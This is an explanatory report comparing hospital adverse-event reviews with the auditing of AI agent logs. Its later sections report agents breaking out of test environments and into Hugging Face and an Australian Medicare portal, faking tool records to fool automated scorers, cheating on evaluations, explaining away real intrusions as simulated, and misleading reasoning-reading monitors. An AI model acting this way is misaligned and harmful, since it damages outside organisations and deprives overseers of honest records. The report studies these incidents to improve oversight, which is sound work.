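The full review was the best standard available, but it could not find injuries that nobody had written down. The tool's institute partly funded the study, and every investigator had some affiliation with the institute. Neither fact explains a gap as large as 354 to 4, but researchers who did not help develop or promote the tool should confirm its near-perfect accuracy.

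### Rates from later trigger-tool reviews

The reviewers found adverse events in 33.2 per cent of admissions at those three hospitals, and two larger reviews have since found them in about a quarter. *Adverse Events in Hospitals* (2022), from the HHS Office of Inspector General, the US health department's internal watchdog, covers 770 patients who left 629 hospitals in October 2018. All were on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older and disabled people. The review found harm in 25 per cent of the patients. Twelve per cent had at least one adverse event at levels F to I, and another 13 per cent had only temporary harm.

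To catch missed events, the office had a second reviewer screen any record in which a nurse found no sign of harm. If a patient returned to hospital within 30 days, the record went to a physician automatically. Physicians read the full records of 393 of the 834 admissions and could add events that the nurses had not flagged. The other 441 admissions had only the two screenings, so an injury without a trigger could still have gone unnoticed.

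Bates and colleagues reviewed 2,809 admissions from 2018 at 11 Massachusetts hospitals for *The Safety of Inpatient Health Care* (2023). They found 978 adverse events, with at least one in 23.6 per cent of admissions. Drugs caused 39 per cent of the events, and surgery and other procedures caused 30 per cent. An injury counted even if it required only additional monitoring, according to NEJM Journal Watch.

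The two reviews differ more on preventability. Physicians considered 43 per cent of the Medicare events preventable, but only 23 per cent of those in Massachusetts. Medicare patients are older and sicker, which might make more of their injuries unavoidable, so much of the difference probably comes from how the physicians judged preventability.

The Office of Inspector General also went back to the hospitals to check whether staff already knew about the harm its reviews had found. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* estimated that hospitals' reporting systems had captured 14 per cent of the events from the review of 2008 patients. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* reported that hospitals had captured about half of the events among the 2018 patients. Staff often did not think of the missed events as harm, or said that recording them was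 not standard practice.

Hospitals report still fewer events externally. According to the office's companion memorandum, *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of 94 captured events, and they reported five. Medicare's lists of hospital-acquired conditions, which it uses to reduce payments to hospitals, covered 5 per cent and 2 per cent of the harm events in the 2018 sample.

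### A lower threshold or better detection

A rate of 25 per cent is almost seven times New York's 3.7 per cent. We can use the severity grades to estimate how much of the difference comes from counting milder injuries. The table leaves out events below a threshold close to the Harvard one.

| Review | All harm | Harm near the Harvard threshold | Share of the gap with New York due to milder harm |
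|---|---|---|---|
| Three hospitals, 2004 | 49 events per 100 admissions | 21 events per 100 admissions | About 62% |
| Medicare patients, 2018 | 25% of patients | 12% of patients | About 61% |
| Massachusetts, 2018 | 23.6% of admissions | At most 11.2% of admissions | At least 62% |

In the Medicare review, for example, the gap with New York is 21.3 percentage points, and temporary harm accounts for 13 of them. For Massachusetts, the table uses the 316 events that Bates and colleagues graded as serious or worse, where serious harm is harm that led to substantial intervention or prolonged recovery. Some admissions may have had two such events, so the rate is at most 11.2 per cent. The match with the Harvard threshold is approximate in every row, but milder harm accounts for about three fifths of the gap in all three reviews.

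Better detection can explain at most roughly the other two fifths, and other causes account for part of that. Hospital patients in 2018 were sicker than those in 1984, and the Medicare sample excluded most younger adults. The trigger tool studies also counted injuries that care had only contributed to, while New York's reviewers had to find that care had more likely than not caused the injury.

Little evidence suggests that a trigger list finds more harm than the 18 older screening criteria. Studies using those criteria found adverse events in 12.2 per cent of admissions in Ireland and 12.9 per cent in New Zealand, about the same as the 12 per cent in the Medicare review once temporary harm is excluded. The patients and health systems differed, so the similar rates are weak evidence on their own. In a fair test, two teams would review the same charts, one with each list, and count only injuries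 that meet the same definition.

The results for the worst injuries also suggest that the reviews' totals differ because of the threshold for counting harm. Seven patients in the Massachusetts sample died from adverse events, or 0.25 per cent of admissions, whereas the New York figures imply about 0.5 per cent. If New York's reviewers had missed most of the serious harm that modern methods detect, the Massachusetts figure should be much higher than theirs, unless care has become much safer since. As in the Australian-American gap, most of the extra harm is minor. The Medicare review found a higher death rate, 1.4 per cent of patients, but most of those who died had several serious illnesses. One had lung cancer that had spread, and bled to death while taking blood thinners for an irregular heartbeat.

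Rules on timing also affect the harm rates measured with trigger tools. The HHS Office of Inspector General cites a review of 9,017 patient stays in eight hospitals, where 21 per cent of stays involved harm that arose during the stay. Including harm already present on admission raised the figure to 33 per cent.

### Language models as chart screeners

Most of the work in all these reviews is reading, so researchers have begun to use large language models, which can interpret free text such as a doctor's notes, for the first reading. *Large Language Models for Drug-Related Adverse Events in Oncology Pharmacy*, a review of work on cancer patients, describes a system that searched the charts of about 9,000 patients for side effects of immunotherapy. The system cut chart review time from about nine weeks to ten minutes and found a larger share of the side effects than diagnosis codes did.

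Another study in the same review compared a model against diagnosis codes on new cases as they arose. The model had a mean sensitivity of about 95 per cent and a specificity of about 94 per cent, yet only about 15 per cent of the encounters it flagged contained an adverse event. For all three figures to hold, adverse events must have been rare, at about 1.1 per cent of encounters. In 10,000 encounters, the model would then flag about 105 of the 110 with an event and about 590 of the 9,890 without one.

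Treating the model's flags as the harm rate would give a figure of 7 per cent instead of 1.1. The review therefore recommends using such results to decide which charts a person should read, not as final judgements. Reviewers would then have 93 per cent fewer charts to read.

Sensitivity is harder to establish, because reviewers must read encounters the model did not flag to find the events it missed. In this example, about 9,300 encounters are unflagged, and five or six of them contain an event. If reviewers checked 500 at random, they would most likely find none of these events. Even if the model had missed 40, they could expect to find only about two. A credible estimate of sensitivity therefore requires people to read a large number of unflagged charts, and the same problem applies to automated review of agent logs. Using diagnosis codes as the reference standard would avoid the reading,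 but the codes miss many injuries.

*Screening for Missed Opportunities for Diagnosis in the ED Using eTriggers* tested commercial language models on 288 emergency department visits, looking for diagnoses that staff could have made but didn't. The models were about equally good at telling visits with a missed diagnosis from those without one. But when they had to answer yes or no, some required more evidence than others for a yes, and their agreement with physicians varied. Forster and colleagues had found similar differences between strict and lenient physicians. Two hospitals could therefore get different rates from the same charts by using different models. The visits came from groups that automated triggers had selected for review, so the results don't show how well the models would find missed diagnoses among emergency patients in general.

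Other studies gave the models a narrower task. Cheligeer, Southern and colleagues (2025), in *Utilizing large language models for detecting hospital-acquired conditions*, looked for a single complication, blood clots in the lung. The systematic review *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* covers 26 studies of clinical notes and similar records. Many of them tested whether a model could pick out mentions of a drug reaction. In one study it describes, GPT-4 had an F1 score of 0.921 on this kind of task. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct.

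Models scored much lower when they had to decide which side effects a cancer patient had actually suffered. In the oncology review, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored between 0.56 and 0.59 on that task at two medical centres. The tasks and data differ, and these models are several generations old, so newer ones may do considerably better. But a chart can mention a reaction because a doctor feared it, ruled it out or was recording one from years ago, so a model that finds every mention still has to work out which ones describe an injury.

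## What an agent's action log shows, and who may read it

A hospital chart mixes facts, such as a laboratory result, with opinions, such as a doctor's suspicion of a drug reaction. An AI agent's action log is similar, because software records what the agent did and the responses it received, while the agent writes the explanations. An auditor has to tell these entries apart before deciding what a log can prove.

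### One session, entry by entry

In the earlier example, a shop asks an agent to clear a backlog of refund requests. The log opens with the shop's instruction, which might be to refund anything returned within 30 days and refuse the rest. Without this entry, a reviewer couldn't tell a mistaken payment from one the shop wanted.

The reasoning text, also called the chain of thought, comes next. Many models write it before they act. The agent might write that a parcel came back on day 28, so the customer is entitled to a refund. It then makes a tool call, in this case a request to the payment system to send $60 to the customer's card. The payment system's reply is the tool output, which might be a line confirming the payment. The agent repeats this cycle for each request, and the session ends with a final report in which it tells the shop that it has dealt with all 200.

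Suppose two customers share a name and the agent pays the wrong one. The log contains the request, the lookup and the payment, so a careful reviewer could find the mistake. The customer who is still owed $60 complains two weeks later, but the complaint goes to the shop's inbox, not the log. A reviewer who read only the agent's reasoning text and final report would think the session had gone well.

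Reviewers also need to read the session as a whole. In explaining why it paused internal use of a long-running model, OpenAI warns that each step can look acceptable on its own while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would have approved. For example, a reviewer who checks $60 refunds one at a time could miss that forty of them went to the same card.

| | Hospital record | Agent action log |
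|---|---|---|
| Actions | Staff write down what they think matters, often afterwards | Software records each tool call as it happens, unless the logging fails |
| Outcome | Covers the patient until discharge, and again if the patient returns to the same hospital | Covers whatever came back to the agent before the session ended |
| Author | The staff who gave the care, along with laboratories and other departments | Software records the calls and outputs, and the agent writes the reasoning and the final report |
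| How long it lasts | Usually years, so researchers can review old admissions | Depends on who holds it and what they choose to store |

### How complete the record is

The most thorough public test of agent logs as evidence followed an attack in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills in an environment it had meant to seal off from the internet. Many of the tasks could not be solved as intended. Agents found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were mainly looking for ways to fool the program that would score their work.

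OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the logs, two from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The researchers could establish that about 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a single unreleased research model. They could also follow the attack from stage to stage and trace assignments from one agent to the next. Reviewers can rarely follow a chain of decisions so closely in hospital charts.

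Each transcript, the log of one agent's session, gave approximate start and end times but not the times of individual actions, which the investigators had to reconstruct. Most transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and some broke off early. To estimate how much was missing, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that they had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the activity on the main message board, and that these transcripts recorded a bit over 90 per cent of the activity itself. With a sample of only 100 messages, the second figure could be off by about six points either way.

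That coverage is fairly good compared with the Australian hospital records, 53 per cent of which lacked a required component. But the check covered only the main message board. Agents also passed some files and messages through other services, for which the investigators had no comparable record.

An agent with enough access can also falsify its own log. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7 per cent, contained tool calls that did not match what the agent had run. In one, the log showed a command that should have returned one word, but the output was a different word. All the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, and the steps the agents took to set them up were visible in the logs. More careful falsifications would be harder to spot, and they could not rule out having missed some. As far as they could tell, the falsifications were meant to deceive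 the automated scorer rather than human readers.

OpenAI states in its technical report on the incident that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the altered entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave to the investigators. The graders and monitors may use a separate copy, or OpenAI may not have regarded the small tests as affecting the logs. An auditor should therefore ask where the software makes each entry, because a record made outside the environment the agent can reach is much better evidence than one made inside it.

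### Where the log stops

Hospitals learn about many late injuries because the patient comes back. An organisation harmed by an agent does not usually appear in the agent's next session, so the evidence of harm is often in someone else's records.

OpenAI first learned of the break-in from the victim, Hugging Face, which disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity inside its own systems. While investigating, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Until the companies compared these details on 20 July, neither had connected OpenAI's record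 of the agents' actions with Hugging Face's record of the damage.

Together, the records showed that the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's server workers and downloaded four private code repositories. Wijk and colleagues had agreed with OpenAI not to examine the extent of the security breach, so their report is far more informative about how the agents behaved than about how much harm they did.

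In Australia, the affected agency waited much longer to hear from the company that held the log. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent that had been researching medical spending broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review that spanned "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September. The log had held evidence of the breach for up to 54 days before OpenAI documented it, and at least 29 more days passed before OpenAI told the agency.

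OpenAI attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's own systems had not detected the breach. At a later parliamentary hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer agreed that the breach might not have been discovered without the email. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Services Australia then checked its own logs to confirm that the agent had done no more than OpenAI described, which no one could have confirmed from OpenAI's log alone.

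These cases also show that an agent's log can include the harm itself. When an agent copies private data, the data come back as tool output, so the log records the intrusion whether or not the victim notices. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the clearest example. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched the logs of its own hacking tests and found that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. By the time it published, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

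An agent's log can be better evidence of unauthorised access than the victim's records, but it is a poorer guide to what happened afterwards. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a model published a malicious software package that was publicly available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model's log can show that it used a password stolen from one of those systems, but not what the owners spent on repairs or whether they lost customers. A reviewer could therefore confidently record that harm occurred but be unable to grade its severity.

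### Searching past sessions

Anthropic began its search on 23 July and had found all three incidents by the next day. They involved six of the 141,006 sessions in which the company thought a model could have reached the internet, and the earliest dated from April. Anthropic reported in a later assessment that this search had missed a set of sessions. Staff discovered the omission in August, while collecting transcripts for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January 2026.

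The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other internal work. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This resembles the two-stage review of hospital records, but the first stage passed on only about 2 per cent of the transcripts, compared with 26 per cent of the hospital records in New York.

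These results do not give a reliable harm rate. The first search found six affected sessions in 141,006, or one in about 23,500. The second found seven in 481 million, or one in about 69 million. The first rate is almost 3,000 times the second, although the two searches found nearly the same incidents. They differ so much because the second search included a vast number of sessions in which the agent may have had no chance to reach an outside system. Both searches also covered only one kind of harm, so neither figure would include a session in which a model deleted a colleague's files by mistake.

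### How far to trust the agent's own account

Reasoning text may give reviewers of agent logs an advantage over reviewers of hospital charts, which contain no running account of what the surgeon was thinking, but Anthropic's experience is a reason to be careful with it. In July the company wrote that its models had attacked real organisations because they believed the organisations were part of a simulation, as the models had written in their reasoning. In the later assessment, Anthropic says that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

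Anthropic changed its view after running experiments on the log of Claude Mythos 5, the model that published the malicious package. Researchers restarted the model from points partway through the session and altered the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but went on attacking much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed fresh copies of the model single tool outputs from the session, without the earlier context, and these copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concludes that the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue its task.

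A reader of the log can adopt the agent's mistaken interpretation. Some automated monitors that Anthropic tested would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they read the model's reasoning, which led them to treat the environment as simulated. Human reviewers can be misled in the same way. It would be safer for them to judge from the tool calls and outputs whether harm occurred, and only then read the agent's explanation.

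Reasoning text is more credible when it incriminates the agent. In the Hugging Face attack, agents wrote about cheating and faking their records, and Wijk and colleagues noticed that they made no apparent effort to disguise this reasoning. If an agent writes that it will fake a result and then makes the matching tool call, a reviewer has good evidence that the falsification was no accident. An agent's statement that its target is imaginary is much weaker evidence, because it gives the agent an excuse to continue. The absence of such statements proves little either way, since models do not write down everything that influences their actions.

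Reasoning text may also become less useful as models change. In September 2026 OpenAI reported reduced monitorability for its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, meaning that a person or program reading what the model writes as it works is less able to detect misbehaviour. Auditors who relied on reasoning text might find less harm in a newer model only because it wrote less about what it was doing.

The final report needs the most checking, because in it the agent assesses its own work. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A discharge summary has a milder form of this weakness, since doctors write it about their own care, but a chart reviewer can compare it with nurses' notes and laboratory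 results, which come from other people. In an agent's log, only the instruction and the tool outputs come from a source other than the agent.

### Who holds the logs

In the hospital studies, outsiders chose the records and read the confidential files on the premises. Hospitals could refuse, but in Australia only one did. In New York, the health department's funding probably helped the investigators get permission. The published studies gave totals and described individual patients without naming them.

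Fewer parties hold agent logs. A developer holds the logs of its own tests and training, where the Hugging Face, Medicare and Anthropic incidents all happened. When a business uses an agent, the log may be split between the business, the software supplier and the model's developer. The refund agent's log would contain customers' names, addresses and purchases, so the shop could not simply hand it to a researcher. Organisations that an agent has harmed also have an interest in confidentiality. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript but initially held back the others to protect the organisations involved.

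The terms of the Hugging Face investigation show how much control the holder of the logs can keep. OpenAI set the period that Wijk and colleagues could examine and agreed seven questions with them. It could also remove any non-public information from their report, and it withheld some details of how it had trained and used the research model because it regarded those details as intellectual property. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. They could ask for more data, and received some, but they could not search the company's systems themselves or run the model that had carried out most of the attack.

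They also did not receive a random sample. OpenAI assembled the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, and later added 1,196, some of them duplicates, from agents that had used the message board. This was a sensible way to explain the attack, but OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and transcripts chosen for their connection to an incident cannot show how often such incidents happen.

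Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader. It initially runs for eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. This access might be enough to draw a random sample, although the agreement is meant to investigate four known incidents.

When only the company reads its logs, it also decides what counts as an incident. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki and that the company confirmed this only after Reuters had reported it. The agents first managed to edit the site on 24 May, according to SiliconANGLE, and a moderator noticed them in June. OpenAI said it had historically treated misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend, mostly as a research question. Similarly, on 27 June, before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's staff traced a security alert to agents using an improvised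 message board, and the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop.

OpenAI has since begun a much larger search. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the company is reviewing about 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day, and has told over 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. Like a hospital's count of incident reports, that total can't give a rate of harm without the number of sessions in which an incident could have happened.

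### What the law and the companies' pledges provide

The EU AI Act requires automatic logging in high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and credit decisions. Both the provider and the organisation using the system must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. National authorities can demand the logs if they give reasons, but the Act gives researchers no similar right.

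The Act's logging duties would also miss much of what a harm audit needs. A shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, and the Act largely exempts research and testing done before a product reaches the market. Six months is a short time to keep logs. Anthropic discovered its January incident in August, about seven months later, and could only do so because it had kept the transcripts.

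Australian guidance is broader but not binding. Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency advises that organisations using agents should log outcomes as well as actions (ASD, 2026). If the shop followed this advice, it could attach the customer's complaint to the session that caused it, and a reviewer would have a record closer to a patient's chart.

Illinois's SB 315 and the White House accord of September 2026 both provide for outside audits of AI companies, though the accord is voluntary. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own safety procedures without reading any randomly chosen sessions. Anthropic and OpenAI have also pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. None of these measures appears to guarantee an outsider a random sample of logs. Evaluators working inside the companies are best placed to get one, because they could ask staff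 to draw 1,000 sessions at random from a complete list without the files leaving the building. The company would still have to agree to this and let the evaluators publish their findings.

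## How agent logs are reviewed now

Several groups already read agent logs in bulk, mostly to learn why agents fail at tasks or whether they cheat in tests. Few set out to count harm, but their work still indicates which parts of a harm audit existing methods could handle. The questions are the same as for the hospital studies: which logs the reviewers started from, how they chose and screened them, who judged them and how consistently, what they counted, and what they divided the count by.

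### Sorting failed runs into types

In 2025 Cemri and colleagues published MAST, a taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems, in which several agents divide up a task and pass work to one another. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that their dataset contains 1,642 traces, or logs of single runs. The traces came from seven frameworks, the software packages that coordinate the agents. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes these frameworks as popular, so the dataset covers widely used software, but it is not a random sample of what people do with agents.

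The taxonomy has 14 types of failure in three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the finished work. The types include step repetition, in which an agent repeats work it has already done, and loss of conversation history.

A language model labelled the traces. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), which applies the taxonomy to other agents, reports that the model's labels matched those of experts with 94 per cent accuracy and a kappa of 0.77. Together, these figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 74 per cent agreement, presumably because most types of failure are absent from most logs. If the figures pool yes-or-no decisions about each type, and the model marked failures as present about as often as the experts did, then both marked a failure in roughly two thirds of the cases where either did. For the New York physicians, whose kappa on adverse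 events was 0.61, that share was about half.

The comparison is a little unfair to the physicians. Their kappa measures agreement between two independent teams of experts, while the 0.77 measures how well a model reproduced experts' labels. A model that copied the experts' mistakes would still score well. The physicians' task was probably also harder, because they had to infer whether care caused an injury, whereas a reader can see a repeated step in the log.

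These labels can't be turned into a harm rate, because task failure and harm don't always occur together. Suppose the shop's refund agent gives up on 20 requests and leaves a note asking staff to handle them. It has failed at part of its task, but the only result is a short delay. If it clears all 200 requests but pays the wrong person in five of them, a test that only checks whether the queue is empty will record a success. *Ask Your Advisor* applies the taxonomy only to failed runs with a usable log. That suits a study of failure, but a harm audit that left successful runs unjudged would miss the five wrong payments.

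A taxonomy also depends on which systems its makers studied. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that work for different principals, the people or organisations on whose behalf they act. Some of the failures it lists are not in MAST, because they can arise only when agents have separate principals or private information. Others have a different meaning when the principals' interests conflict. For example, if a buyer's agent tells a seller's agent the most its client would pay, the seller gains and the buyer loses. A reviewer who considered only the seller's interests would see nothing wrong, so an auditor of harm has to decide in advance whose losses count.

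### Finding the step that went wrong

MAST describes the type of failure but not which action caused it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) addresses that question with Who&When, a dataset of failure logs from multi-agent systems. For each log, annotators named the responsible agent, marked the step where it erred, and explained why the run failed.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that experts annotated logs from 127 systems. When researchers tested automated methods on the same task, the best method identified the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases and the right step in 14.2 per cent. Some methods did worse than random guessing. These results date from 2025, and newer models may do considerably better.

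The task is hard because the error a reader notices often results from an earlier one. Suppose the shop uses three agents: one reads customers' emails, another looks up orders and the last sends payments. If the first misreads an order number, the second retrieves the wrong order and the third pays the wrong customer. The wrong payment is the most visible error in the log, but the misreading caused it.

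An auditor who only wants a harm rate can avoid part of this problem, because the wrong payment counts once for the session whichever agent was responsible. The auditor still has to decide whether the agents caused the harm at all, since the fault might lie in the shop's instruction or its order database. This takes the same kind of reasoning backwards from the outcome, so auditors shouldn't treat a method's answer on causation as final if it can't find the decisive step, although choosing between a few possible causes is easier than picking one step out of hundreds.

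*MAESTRO* (2026), which presents a test suite for multi-agent systems, reports that many runs that go wrong finish without producing an error message. A screen for error messages would miss these runs.

The same work compares language models as judges. Three models received the final answer from each run and the correct answer, and they could disagree about why a run had failed even with identical inputs and definitions. They may have disagreed partly because they saw only the end of the run. The physicians who judged short case summaries for Forster and colleagues also lacked the full record and also agreed poorly.

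### Language models as log readers

Transluce, a research group that makes a log-reading tool called Docent, notes that one agent's transcript can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. At about three quarters of a word per token, 200,000 tokens is about 150,000 words, which would take about ten hours to read at an ordinary pace. By comparison, reviewers using the Global Trigger Tool have about 20 minutes for a hospital chart.

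Docent uses a language model to search transcripts for faulty tasks, unexpected behaviour and an agent's weak points. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, uses a similar open-source tool called Inspect Scout. In October 2026 AISI introduced Transect, which helps evaluators follow an agent's work, decide what to investigate closely and check their interpretation against the transcript.

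Inspect Scout runs scanners over the logs. A scanner can search for fixed words or put a question about each log to a language model. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what a word search misses. Agents had scored unexpectedly low on a set of hacking challenges. The researchers read some of the logs and saw that agents were refusing to carry out some steps, often because they considered them too dangerous. The researchers then wrote a scanner that searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". It found a few refusals, but the researchers read further and found clear refusals that contained none of these words.

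A word search for harm would probably do worse than one for refusals. An agent usually gives some explanation when it refuses a step, but it won't flag a mistake it hasn't noticed, such as paying the wrong customer.

Dubois and colleagues, who include researchers from AISI, METR and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), write that the field still lacks a standard approach. Their guide covers log analysis in general, including what an agent can do, how it behaves and whether a test worked as intended, but auditors of harm would need to change parts of it. In the hacking example, the researchers removed empty and incomplete runs before analysing the logs. In a harm audit, the logs of such runs may matter most, because an agent that brings down a server might cut off its own log. The Australian hospital study kept incomplete records in its sample, so its investigators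 could see that reviewers found fewer injuries in them.

The guide also recommends drawing extra logs from rare but important categories, such as mental health crises that make up 5 per cent of a set of conversations. This is a good way to find problems, but anyone who wants an overall rate must then weight the results, as the New York investigators did with their records.

People still have to check a scanner before anyone can rely on its count. Meridian Labs, which publishes Inspect Scout, says the tool can validate scanners against examples labelled by people. Dubois and colleagues say that language-model scanners detect some signals well, such as explicit signs that an agent is gaming its score, but that their effectiveness varies with context.

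### Two searches for cheating

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a search of the institute's own test logs, which were too numerous for people to read in full. Three different language models read each log. Each model had a list of known ways to cheat on that test, with examples of what to include and exclude, and a category for anything else, like the catch-all among the 18 hospital criteria. The models also had information about the intended solution, which an auditor of ordinary sessions would rarely have.

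Each of the three models cited the relevant messages and rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported cases with an average of at least 5. As with the physicians' causation score, small differences near the cutoff can decide whether a case is counted. For example, a case with scores of 9, 3 and 2 would average 4.7 and be left out, but changing the 3 to a 4 would raise the average to 5 and include it. An auditor could have a person read the cited messages whenever one model gave a high score and the others gave low ones, which would take far less time than reading the whole log.

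AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* goes further in testing the automated reader. AISI counts an action as cheating if the model takes it as a shortcut to its goal and it is outside the scope of the task or against the rules. A language model read the reasoning and actions in each run of AISI's hacking tests and marked both whole runs and individual actions for cheating. AISI revised this automated reader several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on cheating that people had found by hand, to estimate how much it missed.

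Every model that AISI tested attempted to cheat some of the time. AISI presents its rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts, which is reasonable as long as few false alarms remain. The estimate of what the monitor missed depends on cheating that people noticed, so it probably understates how much hard-to-spot cheating the monitor missed. The Australian check on the nurses had a similar limit, because a doctor had to recognise an injury before it could count as missed.

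The models' own accounts of their behaviour were unreliable. When AISI questioned them, they did not consistently acknowledge attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their reasoning often did not mention it either.

### How the treatment of cheating changed a result

Reviewers who agree on which runs involved cheating still have to decide what to do with those runs. METR (2026) faced this decision when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

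The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated in the same setup. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions that would reveal the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
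| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure |

An example shows why the three results come in this order. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks, solves two honestly, fails five and cheats on three. Its success rate is 20 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 50 per cent if it counts as success, and 29 per cent (two out of seven) if the three cheating runs are left out.

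The highest of METR's figures is about 24 times the lowest. In the Australian study, the choice of rule for resolving doctors' disagreements changed the rate by a factor of two at most. METR's figures vary much more because a long time horizon depends on results from a few very long tasks. When METR left out the runs with cheating, it had no data for several of these tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other test scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

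A time horizon measures ability rather than harm, but auditors of harm would face a similar choice about sessions they cannot judge. If they found harm in 10 of 1,000 sessions and could not judge another 30, the harm rate would be 1 per cent if they counted the doubtful sessions as harmless and 4 per cent if they counted them as harmful. Leaving those sessions out would also give about 1 per cent, but that figure would not show how many sessions the auditors could not judge.

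### Actions sampled from ordinary use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) comes closer than test logs can to showing how agents behave when people use them for real work. The company drew 998,481 tool calls at random from its public API, the interface through which businesses run Claude in their own software. The calls date from late 2025 and early 2026, and nearly half were for software engineering.

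Claude itself scored each call for risk, from 1 (an error would have no consequences) to 10 (an error could cause substantial harm). It classified 73 per cent of calls as having a person involved in some way and 0.8 per cent as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

The 0.8 per cent figure helps in judging how much agents can do that nobody can undo. It is not a harm rate, because most emails to customers do no damage even though they can't be undone, and a reversible action may do a lot of damage before someone reverses it. An agent that takes a shop's website offline for a day has caused a loss even if staff can restore the site.

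The 0.8 per cent figure is also a share of tool calls, and it can't be converted into a share of sessions because Anthropic cannot reliably link separate API requests into sessions. If every session had 100 tool calls and the irreversible ones were scattered at random, about 55 per cent of sessions would contain at least one. If they were all in sessions made up entirely of irreversible calls, such as sending emails, only 0.8 per cent would. Sampling calls also gives more weight to agents that make many calls, just as sampling days in hospital instead of admissions would give more weight to long stays.

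Privacy rules prevented Anthropic's researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand, so they checked Claude's ratings against internal data where they could. Claude was nearly always right when it judged that no person was involved, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. The 73 per cent figure for human involvement is therefore an upper bound.

A similar bias in the ratings of irreversibility would matter more, because irreversible actions are rare. If Claude had wrongly labelled 0.5 per cent of the reversible calls as irreversible, those mistakes would make up about five eighths of the 0.8 per cent of calls labelled irreversible. False reports cause the same problem in a hospital review when few patients have been injured.

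Another limit of the study is that Claude saw only the context around each call, and often could not tell whether an action was real. Some of the riskiest groups of calls seemed to involve the theft of passwords and other data, but Anthropic believes many of these were security tests. Anthropic also could not determine whether the financial trades Claude ordered took place. To find out, a harm auditor would have to ask the businesses that run the agents, because Anthropic does not hold their records.

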